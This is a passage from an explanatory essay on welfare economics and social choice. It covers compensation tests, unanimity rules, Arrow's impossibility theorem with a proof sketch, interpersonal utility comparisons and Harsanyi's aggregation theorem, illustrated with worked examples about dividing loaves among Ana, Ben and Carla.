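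Adding up money values also creates an inconsistency. Feldman describes a 1974 example by Robin Boadway in which two states contain the same goods, divided efficiently but differently. Neither passes Kaldor's test against the other, yet if relative prices differ between the states, the money gains can exceed the money losses for a move in either direction. This happens because analysts value each move at the prices that hold after it. At those prices, people could reach their old level of satisfaction with cheaper baskets than the ones they used to have, so restoring everyone's old level of satisfaction seems to cost less than the available goods are worth, even though there are no extra goods. According to Feldman, later work found that this is the normal result when relative prices change and people substitute cheaper goods for more expensive ones. Analysts can avoid the inconsistency by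 assuming that relative prices stay the same, which is reasonable for a footbridge but less so for a national tariff.

The method is particularly awkward for redistribution. If a programme takes 100 euros from Ana, spends 10 on administration and gives 90 to Ben, it loses 10 euros overall. It therefore fails the test however rich Ana is, and abolishing it passes.

In 2026, Circular A-4, the US Office of Management and Budget's guidance to agencies on analysing proposed regulations, still values a dollar the same whoever receives it. The draft of a 2023 revision encouraged agencies to consider giving more weight to people on low incomes. *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (Cordes 2026) reports that the government adopted a revised version but rescinded it in January 2025 and returned to the 2003 text. Cordes, who reviewed the draft for the government,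 would rather have agencies report separately who gains and who loses, and leave the weighing to decision-makers. In October 2026 Leiserson objected, in *Reforming regulation*, that the standard method treats taxes and benefit payments as transfers that cancel out. When the Treasury moved to reverse part of a crackdown on tax avoidance by large partnerships, its analysis counted 163 million dollars of paperwork savings and no other material effect, although the Treasury had expected the whole crackdown to raise over 100 billion dollars in a decade.

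### Whether losses even out

Hicks offered a further defence in 1941, which HET Website summarises. Those who lose from one policy may gain from the next, so if a society applies the test consistently, everyone may benefit in the long run even without compensation.

Over many policies that pass Kaldor's test, a person's gains can outweigh her losses. Suppose each policy gives a winner 3 euros and costs a loser 2, and each person has an even chance of being on either side. She then gains half a euro per policy on average, and her chance of being behind is about 17% after 10 independent policies and about 2% after 100. But if she has only a 30% chance of winning each time, she loses half a euro per policy on average and has about a 98% chance of being behind after 100 policies, even though each policy passed the test.

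So the defence needs a large number of policies, and it needs the same people not to keep losing. Measuring gains by willingness to pay makes the second condition harder to meet, because it repeatedly tilts decisions towards the rich. The individual losses also have to be small enough to recover from. Someone who loses their occupation at 55 may not live to benefit from later reforms, and Glick and Lozada (2025) argue that free trade often does significant and lasting harm to workers. Little replied to Hicks that nothing guarantees the losers a later policy that makes up for their loss. The defence seems plausible for frequent, minor decisions, such as those about road junctions, but not for the closure of a town's main employer.

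Where the conditions hold, everybody could prefer in advance to live in a society that uses the test. The Pareto rule would then support adopting the test as a general practice, even though it supports few of the individual decisions made using the test.

### Unanimity as a way of making decisions

Another way to protect losers is to give them a veto. In 1896 the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell proposed that parliaments vote on each item of public spending together with the taxes to pay for it, and that they require something close to unanimity. He reasoned that if a project is worth more than it costs, some way of sharing the cost leaves everybody better off. If no way of sharing it can win nearly everyone's consent, the project probably isn't worth the money. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock built on this idea in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), a study of the voting rules people would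 agree to when they set up a constitution.

Unanimity here is a procedure for deciding what to do, whereas the Pareto rule ranks states. The procedure can block a change that would benefit everyone, and which the Pareto rule therefore ranks as better. Suppose Ben would accept the road for 60 euros. If he has a veto and knows that Ana would pay 100, he may hold out for 99. If ten households along the route each hold out for nearly all the money available, the road never gets built, even though there was enough to satisfy them all.

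Like the "only if" reading of the Pareto rule, a strict unanimity rule protects the starting point, however it arose. Suppose Ana has 90 of the 100 loaves because her family once seized a bakery from Ben's family. Any plan to return some of the loaves needs her consent. Hicks noted that a society can reach only some of the Pareto-optimal states from a given starting point without making anybody worse off. If Ana cares only about her own bread, those states all leave her with at least 90 loaves. Compensation has the same bias when officials measure losses from the existing state. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833, Parliament granted the slave owners 20 million pounds for their loss and nothing to the people they had enslaved.

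Vetoes can also prevent people from meeting ordinary obligations. *Equity and the Pareto Principle* gives the example of an academic job, which ought to go to the best-qualified candidate even though each of the others would be better off if chosen. If every applicant had a veto, the university might never hire anyone. Wicksell saw part of the difficulty himself, and wrote that justice in taxation presupposes justice in the existing distribution of property.

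The usual reply is that vetoes protect minorities. Under majority rule, Ben and Carla could vote to take all of Ana's loaves, including any she had baked herself. The next month Ana could offer Carla a better deal and the two of them could take Ben's. Buchanan and Tullock weigh the risk of being outvoted against the time and bargaining needed to reach a decision. When a larger share of people must agree, the risk falls but decisions take more time and bargaining. They conclude that people would sensibly choose unanimity, or something near it, for decisions where being outvoted could hurt them most, and smaller majorities for everything else.

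This is a good argument for some vetoes, but a veto protects people only against change. A minority that suffers under the existing arrangement gains little from a veto, because those who benefit from the arrangement have vetoes too. A legal right can do more, since it can apply to existing arrangements as well as new proposals. A court that enforces a right not to be enslaved can free people without their owners' consent, which a unanimity rule would require.

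## Arrow's theorem and comparisons between people

The compensation tests use money to rank states that the Pareto rule leaves unranked. An election does this kind of ranking without money, by combining each person's ranking of the options into one ranking for the group. If a method like this worked for social states, it would complete the Pareto ranking without anyone having to weigh Ana's gains against Carla's losses.

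Majority voting is the obvious candidate. Suppose the three colleagues are choosing among three ways to divide their 100 loaves, and each cares only about getting more bread.

| Division | Ana | Ben | Carla |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Q | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| R | 20 | 0 | 80 |

Ben and Carla prefer Q to P, Ana and Carla prefer R to Q, and Ana and Ben prefer P to R. Whichever division they have, a majority prefers another, so majority voting produces a cycle. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. Sen notes that majority voting tends to be inconsistent whenever people are dividing something and each wants the largest share. These are also the cases in which the Pareto rule most needs supplementing.

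### Arrow's conditions

In 1950 Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other method does better. He assumed at least three social states and a finite number of people, each of whom ranks all the states from best to worst, with ties allowed. A method has to turn these rankings into a single ranking for society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their now standard form, as follows.

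- **Unrestricted domain:** the method gives a result whatever rankings people have.
- **Social ordering:** the result is complete and transitive, so it leaves no pair unranked and contains no cycles.
- **Weak Pareto principle:** if everybody strictly prefers x to y, society ranks x above y.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** society's ranking of x against y depends only on how each person ranks x against y.
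- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no person whose strict preferences society follows on every pair of states, whatever everybody else prefers.

Arrow proved that no method satisfies all five conditions. Majority voting fails only the social ordering condition, because it can produce cycles. The Pareto rule also fails only that condition, because it leaves some pairs of states unranked.

Independence is the least obvious of the five conditions. The Borda count, a voting method, violates it. With four states, each person gives 4 points to her favourite, 3 to the next, then 2 and 1. Ana ranks the states w, x, y, z, while Ben and Carla both rank them x, w, y, z. State x wins with 11 points to w's 10. If Ana moves x to the bottom of her list, x drops to 9 points and w wins, although nobody has changed how they rank w relative to x.

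### The proof

A group is decisive over x against y if society ranks x above y whenever every member strictly prefers x to y, whatever everyone else prefers. A dictator is one person who is decisive over every pair. The proof starts with a large decisive group and shrinks it.

The group that contains everybody is decisive over every pair. This is just the weak Pareto principle in other words.

Next, a group that can prevail on one pair can prevail on all of them. Suppose society ranks x above y when the members of some group G prefer x to y and everybody else prefers y to x. Take any third state z, and let people have these rankings:

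- members of G put x above y, and y above z
- everybody else puts y above both x and z, with x and z in any order.

By assumption, society ranks x above y. Everybody prefers y to z, so by the weak Pareto principle society ranks y above z. By transitivity it ranks x above z. We have fixed preferences between x and z only for the members of G, and by independence the position of y doesn't affect how society ranks x against z. So G is decisive over x against z.

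The same reasoning works with z at the top. Let the members of G put z above x and x above y, while everybody else puts both z and y above x. Everybody prefers z to x, so society ranks z above x, again by the weak Pareto principle. Society also ranks x above y, and therefore z above y, so G is decisive over z against y. Repeating these two moves takes us from any pair of states to any other.

The last step is to show that a decisive group with two or more members contains a smaller decisive group. Split G into two parts, G1 and G2, and consider the pattern of preferences that produced the cycle over bread:

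| People | Ranking |
| --- | --- |
| G1 | x, y, z |
| G2 | y, z, x |
| everybody else | z, x, y |

All the members of G prefer y to z, so society ranks y above z. It must also rank x against y. If it puts y above x, it sides with G2 against everybody else, and by the previous step G2 is decisive over every pair. If it puts x above y or ties them, then x is above z because y is, so society sides with G1 against everybody else, and G1 is decisive over every pair.

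Either way, we have a smaller decisive group. Because there are finitely many people, we can repeat the split until the decisive group has only one member, who is a dictator.

The proof uses the Pareto principle once to get started and twice more to extend decisiveness from one pair of alternatives to the others. Dropping the principle makes the other four conditions compatible, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives two unattractive examples of what then becomes possible. Society could adopt a ranking fixed in advance, whatever people want, or always reverse one chosen person's ranking. Arrow thought only "a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want" could justify rejecting the principle.

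The spreading step causes most of the problem. Suppose we want Ben to prevail over everybody else when he is starving and needs one of Ana's hundred loaves. Under Arrow's conditions, he must then prevail on every other pair of states too, including one where he has 99 loaves and wants Ana's last one. Sen points out that Arrow's conditions together require a method to rank states only by who prefers which, regardless of what the states are like.

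### Treating disagreement as a tie

The shrinking step relies on full transitivity, which requires x to be better than z whenever x is at least as good as y and y is better than z. Sen found in 1969 that Arrow's other conditions become compatible if "better than" has to be transitive but "equally good" does not. His example was the Pareto extension rule, which treats x as at least as good as y unless y is Pareto-superior to x, so every pair that the Pareto rule leaves unranked becomes a tie.

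For the four states of the second section, the extension rule keeps the Pareto verdicts and ties C with both A and B. As we saw there, B is better than A, so these ties aren't transitive, and the rule gives up that part of the social ordering condition. It is still complete and never produces a cycle of "better than". (This version uses the strong Pareto principle. Some writers use the weak one, which also ties A with B, and C with D.)

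This may seem a small sacrifice. Arrow defended transitivity by arguing that a society's final choice shouldn't depend on the route it takes, and Charles Plott showed in 1973 that transitivity of "better than" is enough to ensure this. For example, officials could first compare A with C and B with D, keep the unbeaten options, and then compare those. They would end up with B and C, just as they would if they compared all four at once.

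The drawback of this method is that it gives everybody a veto. If Carla prefers A to C, then C can't be better than A, even if a million other people prefer C. Allan Gibbard proved in 1969 that any other method of this type has the same defect in some form. If a method satisfies unrestricted domain, independence and the weak Pareto principle, and its results are complete and "better than" is transitive, then some group forms an oligarchy. Society ranks x above y if every oligarch strictly prefers x, and never does so if even one of them strictly prefers y.

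Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, gives a short proof. Let G be the smallest decisive group. Suppose that Ana, a member of G, prefers x to y, but society ranks y above x. Let w be another state, which Ana ranks between x and y, G's other members rank below both, and everybody outside G ranks above y. All of G prefers x to w, so society ranks x above w. Since society ranks y above x, it also ranks y above w. But only G's other members prefer y to w. Their preference has prevailed over everybody else's, so by the spreading step they are decisive without Ana, which contradicts the assumption that G is the smallest decisive group. The same argument works if several members share Ana's preference.

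A dictatorship is an oligarchy with one member. If a method must treat everyone alike, the oligarchy must include the whole society, because a smaller one would give its members a veto that others lack.

Weymark also considers giving up completeness while keeping full transitivity. The result is again an oligarchy, except that a disagreement between two oligarchs now leaves a pair unranked. If the method must also treat people alike and satisfy the strong Pareto principle, the only possible method is the Pareto rule itself. So a method that uses only people's rankings, takes the states two at a time, treats people alike and gives transitive results can't rank any pair that the Pareto rule leaves unranked.

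### Using more information about each person

The theorem assumes that the method must work for every possible set of rankings, but sometimes we know that people's preferences follow a pattern. If Ana wants the office at 18 degrees, Carla at 20 and Ben at 22, and each likes a temperature less the further it is from their favourite, then 20 degrees beats any other temperature in a majority vote. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting never produces a cycle when preferences have a single peak along a common line and the number of voters is odd. Some evidence from organised public deliberations suggests that discussion can bring people's rankings closer to this pattern. That could help with the thermostat, but the divisions of bread have no such line, because moving towards one person's ideal division can mean moving away from two others' in different ways.

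Dropping independence allows rules such as the Borda count, which produces a complete and transitive ranking, satisfies the weak Pareto principle and has no dictator. But the Borda count treats a step of one place in Ana's list as equal to a step of one place in Ben's. This comparison between people is arbitrary, because one place might separate two states that Ana barely distinguishes and two that matter a great deal to Ben. Voters can also exploit the rule by misreporting their preferences.

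The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Arrow's theorem describes a better case against independence, from the economist Marc Fleurbaey. Suppose Ann has ten apples and two oranges, Bob has three apples and eleven oranges, and the alternative is to move some fruit from Bob to Ann. Whether either of them envies the other depends on how each ranks a third state, in which they have swapped baskets. A method that favours states without envy has to use those rankings to compare the first two states, but independence forbids this. Fleurbaey would replace independence with a weaker condition that also allows the method to use which states each person finds exactly as good as the two being compared.

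This approach can rank many pairs that the Pareto rule can't, without anyone having to say whether Ann or Bob is more satisfied. But the additional rankings depend on an idea of fair shares, so they will convince only people who accept that idea. Someone who thinks only preference satisfaction matters has no obvious reason to care about envy as such.

Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's theorem still holds if we keep independence and add information about how strongly each person prefers one state to another, as long as we can't compare different people. The size of a gap in one person's utilities has meaning only relative to her other gaps, so Carla's 5 in A and 4 in C could just as well be 1,000 and 0. A method that considers only A and C has just one gap for each person, so it can use only which of the two states she prefers.

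### Total, leximin and product

Suppose the numbers in the table measure the colleagues' utilities on a common scale. At least three rules then become available. One ranks states by the sum of the utilities, and another by their product. The third, leximin, ranks states by the utility of whoever is worst off in each. If those utilities are equal, it compares the second worst off, and so on.

| State | Ana, Ben, Carla | Total | From worst off to best off | Product |
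| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5, 5, 5 | 15 | 5, 5, 5 | 125 |
| B | 6, 5, 5 | 16 | 5, 5, 6 | 150 |
| C | 9, 9, 4 | 22 | 4, 9, 9 | 324 |
| D | 4, 4, 4 | 12 | 4, 4, 4 | 64 |

The total and the product both give the order C, B, A, D. Leximin gives B, A, C, D. All three agree with the Pareto rule on the four pairs it ranks, and they also rank the other two.

Leximin needs its tie-breaking rule to agree with the strong Pareto principle. If we compared only the worst-off person in each state, A and B would tie at 5 and C and D would tie at 4, and both ties would violate the principle. The philosopher John Rawls endorsed a rule of the leximin form in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), but he applied it to people's shares of income, opportunities and other general-purpose goods, not to their utilities.

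Moving from B to C gives Ana 3 more and Ben 4 more and takes 1 from Carla, so the total rises by 6. Leximin still ranks B above C because the move lowers the worst position from 5 to 4, and it would do so even if Ana and Ben each gained a million. Many people find that extreme. But ranking by total puts a state with 23 for Ana and nothing for Ben or Carla above C, which is also hard to accept. Ranking by product avoids both results, since it puts C above B and gives the state with 23 for Ana a score of zero.

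### What happens when Carla's numbers grow tenfold

Suppose a second observer accepts the figures for Ana and Ben but thinks Carla's should be ten times as large. Carla's preferences and the relative sizes of the gaps between her numbers stay the same.

| State | Ana, Ben, Carla | Total | From worst off to best off | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5, 5, 50 | 60 | 5, 5, 50 | 1,250 |
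| B | 6, 5, 50 | 61 | 5, 6, 50 | 1,500 |
| C | 9, 9, 40 | 58 | 9, 9, 40 | 3,240 |
| D | 4, 4, 40 | 48 | 4, 4, 40 | 640 |

C falls from first place to third by total utility, because Carla's loss now counts for 10 against a gain of 7 or 8 for the others. Under leximin, C rises from third to first, because Carla is no longer the worst off. The Pareto comparisons stay the same, and so does the order by product, since every product is ten times larger.

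To rank states by their totals, we have to know how Carla's loss compares with what Ana and Ben gain, but we don't need to know who is better off. If we add 10 to each of Carla's original numbers instead of multiplying them, every total rises by 10 and the order stays the same.

Leximin depends on comparisons of levels, meaning who is better off than whom. Adding 10 to Carla's original numbers does affect it, because she then has 14 in C, the worst-off person there has 9, and C moves to the top. But leximin gives the same ranking if we replace all the utilities with their squares, or stretch the scale in any other way that keeps higher numbers higher, as long as we change everyone's numbers in the same way. A ranking by totals can change under such a stretch, as the example with square roots in the first section showed.

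The product requires a zero point for each person, but neither kind of comparison between people. If we subtract 3.9 from each of Carla's original numbers, she has 1.1 in A and B and 0.1 in C and D. The products are then 27.5, 33, 8.1 and 1.6, and C drops to third. The choice of zeros can therefore affect the ranking as much as a direct comparison of gains would. The numbers also have to be positive. If we measure everybody's utility from state D, the products for A, B, C and D are 1, 2, 0 and 0, so C ties with D even though it is Pareto-superior.

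| Rule | What has to be meaningful | Changes that never affect the ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pareto | each person's own order of the states | any change that keeps each person's order |
| Total | the size of one person's gain relative to another's | adding a different constant for each person |
| Leximin | who is better off than whom | any order-preserving change, if it is the same for everybody |
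| Product | a zero for each person, and ratios measured from it | multiplying by a different positive number for each person |

So Arrow's result doesn't rule out a complete ranking once we know more than each person's preferences. Even crude information is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on social choice gives an example of a rule that needs only a poverty line. The rule ranks states with fewer people below the line higher and uses one fixed person's preferences to break ties. With the line at 4.5 on the original scale and Ana breaking ties, the order is B, A, C, D.

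Better information about utilities doesn't settle which rule to use. If both levels and gains can be compared between people but the scale has no natural zero, a 1978 theorem by Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers leaves only a few rules. They kept Arrow's requirements of unrestricted domain, social ordering and independence, and added the strong Pareto principle and equal treatment of people. They also required that someone who will be best off whichever state is chosen shouldn't always get her way, and that people who are indifferent among all the states shouldn't affect the result. The only rules that meet all these requirements are leximin and ranking by total utility, with different ways of breaking ties in the total. For the four states, the choice between B and C therefore remains open, however accurately utilities are compared.

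### Where the comparisons could come from

Arrow shared Robbins's doubts about measuring different people's utility on a common scale, and saw no sense in adding one person's utility to another's. Theorists who disagree have proposed several ways to compare utility between people.

One approach relies on extended preferences, which are preferences between whole lives in other people's positions. We ask Ana whether she would rather be Ben in C or Carla in A, with that person's tastes as well as that person's desk. If she would rather be Ben in C, this suggests that Ben is better off there than Carla is in A. Ana's preferences among gambles over such positions could also show how large the differences are.

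But people may answer differently. Ana may think a calm life with modest ambitions is better than a brilliant and anxious one, and Ben may think the opposite. The usual reply is that they would agree if the description of each life included everything that shapes a person's preferences, such as genes and upbringing. That explains why anybody with Carla's history would want what Carla wants, but it doesn't follow that everybody would agree about whether it is better to be Carla or Ben. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, the paper discussed in the first section, accepts that extended preferences make sense but concludes that they are not a promising basis for comparing well-being if well-being consists in getting what one prefers.

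Another proposal is to give everybody the same scale by convention, with 1 for the state a person likes most and 0 for the one she likes least. On this scale A, B, C and D have totals of 1.4, 1.6, 2 and 0, so C comes first. The method needs only each person's preferences and their relative strengths, and it seems fair because everybody's scale is the same length.

The method is fair only if the distance from worst to best matters equally to everybody, which we have little reason to expect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes one person who is satisfied with cheap food and another who is satisfied only with caviar. If both are at the top of their scales, the method treats them as equally well off, however different their circumstances. Sen has a similar worry about people who adapt to hardship. A labourer who has learned to want only what he can get may have most of his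 wishes fulfilled and still be poor.

The scale also changes when the list of options changes. Suppose we add a fifth state that Ana and Ben would both place at 24 on the original scale and Carla would place at 4. Ana's and Ben's scales stretch to include it, so their gains from C shrink. The totals for A, B and C become 1.1, 1.15 and 0.5, and C falls below A although nobody's view of either state has changed. Arrow's independence condition excludes this kind of dependence on other options.

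Grades are a more familiar common scale. If everybody marks each state as excellent, good, poor or terrible, society can rank the states by their middle grades. With an odd number of people, this method satisfies Arrow's conditions once we restate them for grades. Arrow said in a 2012 interview that his theorem doesn't cover voters who give such grades. But the method requires Ana's "good" to mean the same as Ben's. If some people may be much harsher graders than others, the grades contain no more usable information than plain rankings, and an impossibility result like Arrow's applies again.

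The remaining proposal is to trust the judgement of informed observers. We make such judgements all the time, for example when a parent decides which of two children needs more comfort. Sen cites the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued that we could hardly understand other people's feelings without comparing them to our own. Sen's own example is the burning of Rome, where it's hard to doubt that Nero gained less from the fire than the other Romans lost in total.

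Observers will disagree about closer cases, and then somebody has to combine their opinions, which, as Sen notes, looks like another problem of social choice. If each observer only ranks the states, and society has to merge those rankings under Arrow's conditions, the theorem applies to the observers just as it did to Ana, Ben and Carla.

Perhaps the most useful response is to accept only the comparisons on which all reasonable observers agree. Sen calls this partial comparability. In the second section we multiplied Carla's utility by a weight w and found that C has the highest total whenever w is below 7. Observers who put the weight between one half and 5 can therefore agree that C is best, even though their estimates can differ by a factor of ten. If one of them insists on a weight of 10, C is again unranked against A and B. The procedure resembles the Pareto rule, with observers' estimates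 in place of people's preferences. The number of pairs it can rank depends on how far apart those estimates are and on who counts as reasonable, which Robbins would have called a value judgement.

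## Harsanyi's theorem: from unanimity to a weighted sum

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi found another way to get from the Pareto rule to a complete ranking. He supposed that people rank gambles over social states as well as the states themselves, and that society does the same. If all these rankings follow the standard theory of choice under risk, and society is indifferent whenever everybody is, then society must rank states by a weighted sum of people's utilities. Harsanyi thus derived the adding of utilities, which earlier utilitarians had mostly assumed.

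### Lotteries and expected utility

A lottery assigns a probability to each social state. For the four states in the second section, a coin toss between C and D is a lottery, and so is getting B for certain. Expected utility theory requires a person's preferences over lotteries to meet four conditions.

- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, she prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if she likes p at least as much as q, and q at least as much as r, then she likes p at least as much as r.
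- **Independence:** if she prefers p to q, mixing the same chance of a third lottery into both doesn't change that.
- **Continuity:** if she prefers p to q and q to r, then p with a small enough risk of r is still better than q for her, and r with a small enough chance of p is still worse than q.

If Ana prefers tea to coffee, for example, independence requires her to prefer a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water.

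John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that anyone who meets conditions like these ranks lotteries by their expected utility. That is, we can give each state x a number u(x) so that she prefers whichever lottery p has the higher value of

EU(p) = Σ p(x)·u(x),

where p(x) is the probability of x. This is the cardinal measure of the first section, so replacing u with a·u + b, where a is positive, changes nothing. If Ana's numbers for B, C and D (6, 9 and 4) are utilities of this kind, a coin toss between C and D is worth 6.5 to her, and she prefers it to B.

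The Pareto principles can also apply to lotteries. An ex ante Pareto principle uses each person's ranking of the lotteries before anyone knows the outcome, while an ex post principle compares only the outcomes. Harsanyi's theorem assumes an ex ante principle.

### The theorem and its proof

Harsanyi made three assumptions. Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy expected utility theory, the social ranking of lotteries does so as well, and Pareto indifference holds for lotteries. It follows that there are weights a_1, …, a_n and a constant b such that the social utility of every state x is

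W(x) = a_1·u_1(x) + a_2·u_2(x) + … + a_n·u_n(x) + b.

The constant makes no difference to the ranking.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) give a proof that uses very little mathematics in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. They divide fruit between two people, whom we can call Ana and Ben, but the reasoning works for any states. By Pareto indifference, two states are equally good if Ana has the same utility in both and so does Ben. So we can write W(a, s) for the social utility of any state in which Ana has utility a and Ben has utility s, and choose the scale so that W(0, 0) = 0. We then compare two lotteries.

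- **Joint luck:** a coin toss between (a, s) and (0, 0).
- **Split luck:** a coin toss between (a, 0) and (0, s).

Ana has an even chance of a in both lotteries, and Ben has an even chance of s in both. They are both indifferent, so the lotteries are socially equally good. Because the social ranking follows expected utility,

½W(a, s) + ½W(0, 0) = ½W(a, 0) + ½W(0, s),

and therefore W(a, s) = W(a, 0) + W(0, s).

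The other step is to show that W(a, 0) is proportional to a. Suppose a is between 0 and 1. Ana is indifferent between (a, 0) for certain and a lottery that gives (1, 0) with probability a and (0, 0) otherwise. Ben has 0 either way, so he is indifferent as well, and W(a, 0) = a·W(1, 0). In the same way, W(0, s) = s·W(0, 1). Putting the pieces together gives

W(a, s) = W(1, 0)·a + W(0, 1)·s,

which is a weighted sum, with W(1, 0) as Ana's weight and W(0, 1) as Ben's.

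This proof assumes that states such as (a, 0) and (0, s) exist, so that one person's utility can vary while the other's stays the same. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Harsanyi relied on an assumption of this kind for decades and made it explicit only in 1992. The theorem holds without it, but the proof is harder and more than one set of weights may fit. For instance, if Ana and Ben have identical preferences and we give them identical utilities, weights of 1 and 1 produce the same ranking as weights of 2 and 0.

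This result is consistent with the previous section, where knowing the strength of each person's preferences was no help without comparisons between people. Arrow's conditions of unrestricted domain and independence apply to a method for combining many possible sets of preferences. Harsanyi considers one group of people with the preferences they actually have, so his theorem allows the weights to change if Ana's tastes change.

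### What the strong principle adds

Pareto indifference doesn't require the weights to be positive. A society that ranks states by −u_Ana − u_Ben prefers states with a lower sum of their utilities, yet it satisfies the condition because it is indifferent whenever both of them are. A society that gives Ben a weight of zero, and so ignores his preferences, also satisfies it.

The weak Pareto principle excludes the first of these societies. If Ana's weight were negative, a large gain for her and a tiny gain for Ben would lower the sum, although both of them prefer the change. The weights can't all be zero either, since society would then be indifferent between all states. But the weak principle still allows society to ignore Ben. The strong principle doesn't, because a change that benefits only Ben must raise the sum, which requires his weight to be positive. (Where several sets of weights fit,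 the principle guarantees only that one of them is positive throughout. When Ana and Ben have identical preferences, 3 and −1 fit as well as 1 and 1.)

As the first section showed, the strong principle alone doesn't imply Pareto indifference, because it allows a society to break ties in favour of oak trees. With lotteries and continuity, it does imply Pareto indifference, as long as the principle ranks at least one pair. Suppose everyone is indifferent between two states, but society prefers the one with more oaks. If we add a one-in-a-million chance of a better desk for Ana to the other state, the strong principle requires society to prefer that state instead. The same holds for any smaller chance. But if society ranks by expected utility, a small enough chance of a better desk adds less than the extra oaks do, so society would still prefer the state with more oaks, which violates the principle.

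### Choosing the weights

The premises don't determine how large the weights are. Suppose Ana and Ben have the following utilities in two states, x and y.

| State | Ana | Ben | Total with weights 1 and 1 | Total with weights 1 and 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x | 8 | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| y | 4 | 5 | 9 | 14 |

Ana gains 4 and Ben loses 3 in a move from y to x, so x is better whenever Ana's weight is more than three quarters of Ben's. This means x is better if their weights are equal, and y is better if Ben's weight is twice Ana's. Both rankings satisfy every assumption of the theorem and the strong Pareto principle.

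Choosing between the columns takes an interpersonal comparison, as with Carla's numbers in the previous section. Using equal weights for the sake of fairness doesn't avoid this, because we could double Ben's numbers without changing his preferences, and equal weights would then give the totals in the last column.

Harsanyi accepted this. In a chapter of *Utilitarianism and beyond*, edited by Sen and Williams (1982), he adds a symmetry axiom, which requires the social ranking to treat everyone's utility the same way, and concludes that the weights are equal. To put the utilities on a common scale, he relies on imagining oneself in another person's position with that person's tastes and upbringing, much like the extended preferences of the previous section.

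The same chapter offers a second argument for equal weights. Imagine someone who has to choose between two societies and has the same chance of ending up in each of their n positions. If she maximises her expected utility, she will choose the society with the higher average,

(U_1 + U_2 + … + U_n) / n,

where U_1 is the utility of whoever has the first position, and so on. Rawls used a similar thought experiment but concluded that she should protect herself against the worst position. Harsanyi thought that irrational, because it would require her to give up any benefit, however large and likely, to avoid the slightest risk of something worse. His version does give a reason for equal weights. But the chooser still has to decide how being Ben in one society compares with being Ana in the other, so it doesn't remove the need for interpersonal comparisons.

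Harsanyi also made a more modest claim, which doesn't depend on whether there are facts that make the comparisons correct. A rational person who bets on a horse race acts as if she assigned probabilities to the horses, even if she has little evidence about them. Similarly, an official who chooses y over x and meets the theorem's conditions acts as if Ben's 3 units counted for more than Ana's 4. This makes her comparison explicit, which is useful, but it gives her no reason to prefer that comparison to another.

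### What the utilities measure

Sen had a different doubt, which remains even if we solve the problem of comparing people. The numbers in Harsanyi's sum come from people's choices among gambles, so they may partly reflect how people feel about risk. The sum might therefore not be the total that utilitarians care about.

Suppose we could measure satisfaction without asking about gambles, and everyone's expected-utility number turned out to be its square root. Harsanyi's sum would then be the sum of square roots from the first section, which can favour a more equal state with less total satisfaction. Prioritarians, who give extra weight to gains for people who are badly off, would welcome this, but utilitarians would not. *Lessons from economics* quotes Arrow, who had already objected in 1951 to letting "the tastes of individuals for gambling" govern the distribution of income.

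Weymark's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, first published in 1991, turned Sen's doubt into a formal objection. As Weymark's later *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* explains, it rests on the claim that expected utility theory is an ordinal theory, whereas the utilitarian conclusion requires cardinal utilities. The theory starts from nothing more than the order in which a person ranks lotteries, and many sets of numbers can represent that order. For example, we could replace the expected utility of each lottery with 2 raised to that power. Higher numbers would still go with preferred lotteries. But since

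2^(EU_Ana + EU_Ben) = 2^(EU_Ana) × 2^(EU_Ben),

society would now appear to multiply people's utilities instead of adding them. The social ranking hasn't changed. If the same ranking can look like a sum or a product, it isn't obvious why the theorem should count as an argument for adding.

Harsanyi replied in 1975 that expected utilities show the "subjective importance" of a person's goals, not only a taste for gambling. If Ana would risk a comfortable salary for a small chance of becoming a musician, that is good evidence that music matters a great deal to her, but she might make the same choice if she simply enjoyed risks. John Broome (*Lessons from economics*) thinks Harsanyi reached his answer by confusing two meanings of "utility".

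Broome offers a better defence. Plausibly, calling one benefit larger than another means that it counts for more when we weigh the two against each other. We weigh benefits this way when one person faces a gamble and when one person's gain comes at another's expense. Harsanyi's theorem shows that, given its premises, the same numbers determine how benefits weigh against each other in both kinds of case. This makes it much more natural to treat those numbers as measuring the size of the benefits. Prioritarians can reject this, but they then need another account of what makes one gain larger than another.

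Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, goes further and calls the criticism "a semantic storm in a teacup". She argues that before decision theory, words like "well-being" had no precise quantitative meaning, just as calling one box "twice the size" of another is imprecise until we say whether we mean length or volume. On this view, Harsanyi gave utilitarianism one reasonable precise meaning and showed that utilitarianism in that sense followed from his premises.

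How convincing this is depends on whether people have another way to compare gains, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe several. For example, Ana might judge that moving from a poor desk to a decent one is as big an improvement as moving from the decent desk to an excellent one, yet refuse to swap the decent desk for a coin toss between the other two. If we take both her judgement and her refusal at face value, Sen's distinction is real.

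But the theorem raises a problem for anyone who keeps that distinction. Suppose well-being is comparable between people, and swapping two people's levels of well-being never makes a state better or worse. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that everybody's utility must then depend on well-being in the same way, so everybody must have the same attitude to risks to their well-being. Real people seem to vary from cautious to reckless. Someone who believes in an independent measure of satisfaction and wants to respect all these attitudes must therefore give up either one of the theorem's premises or the claim that swaps make no difference.

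### Diamond's coin

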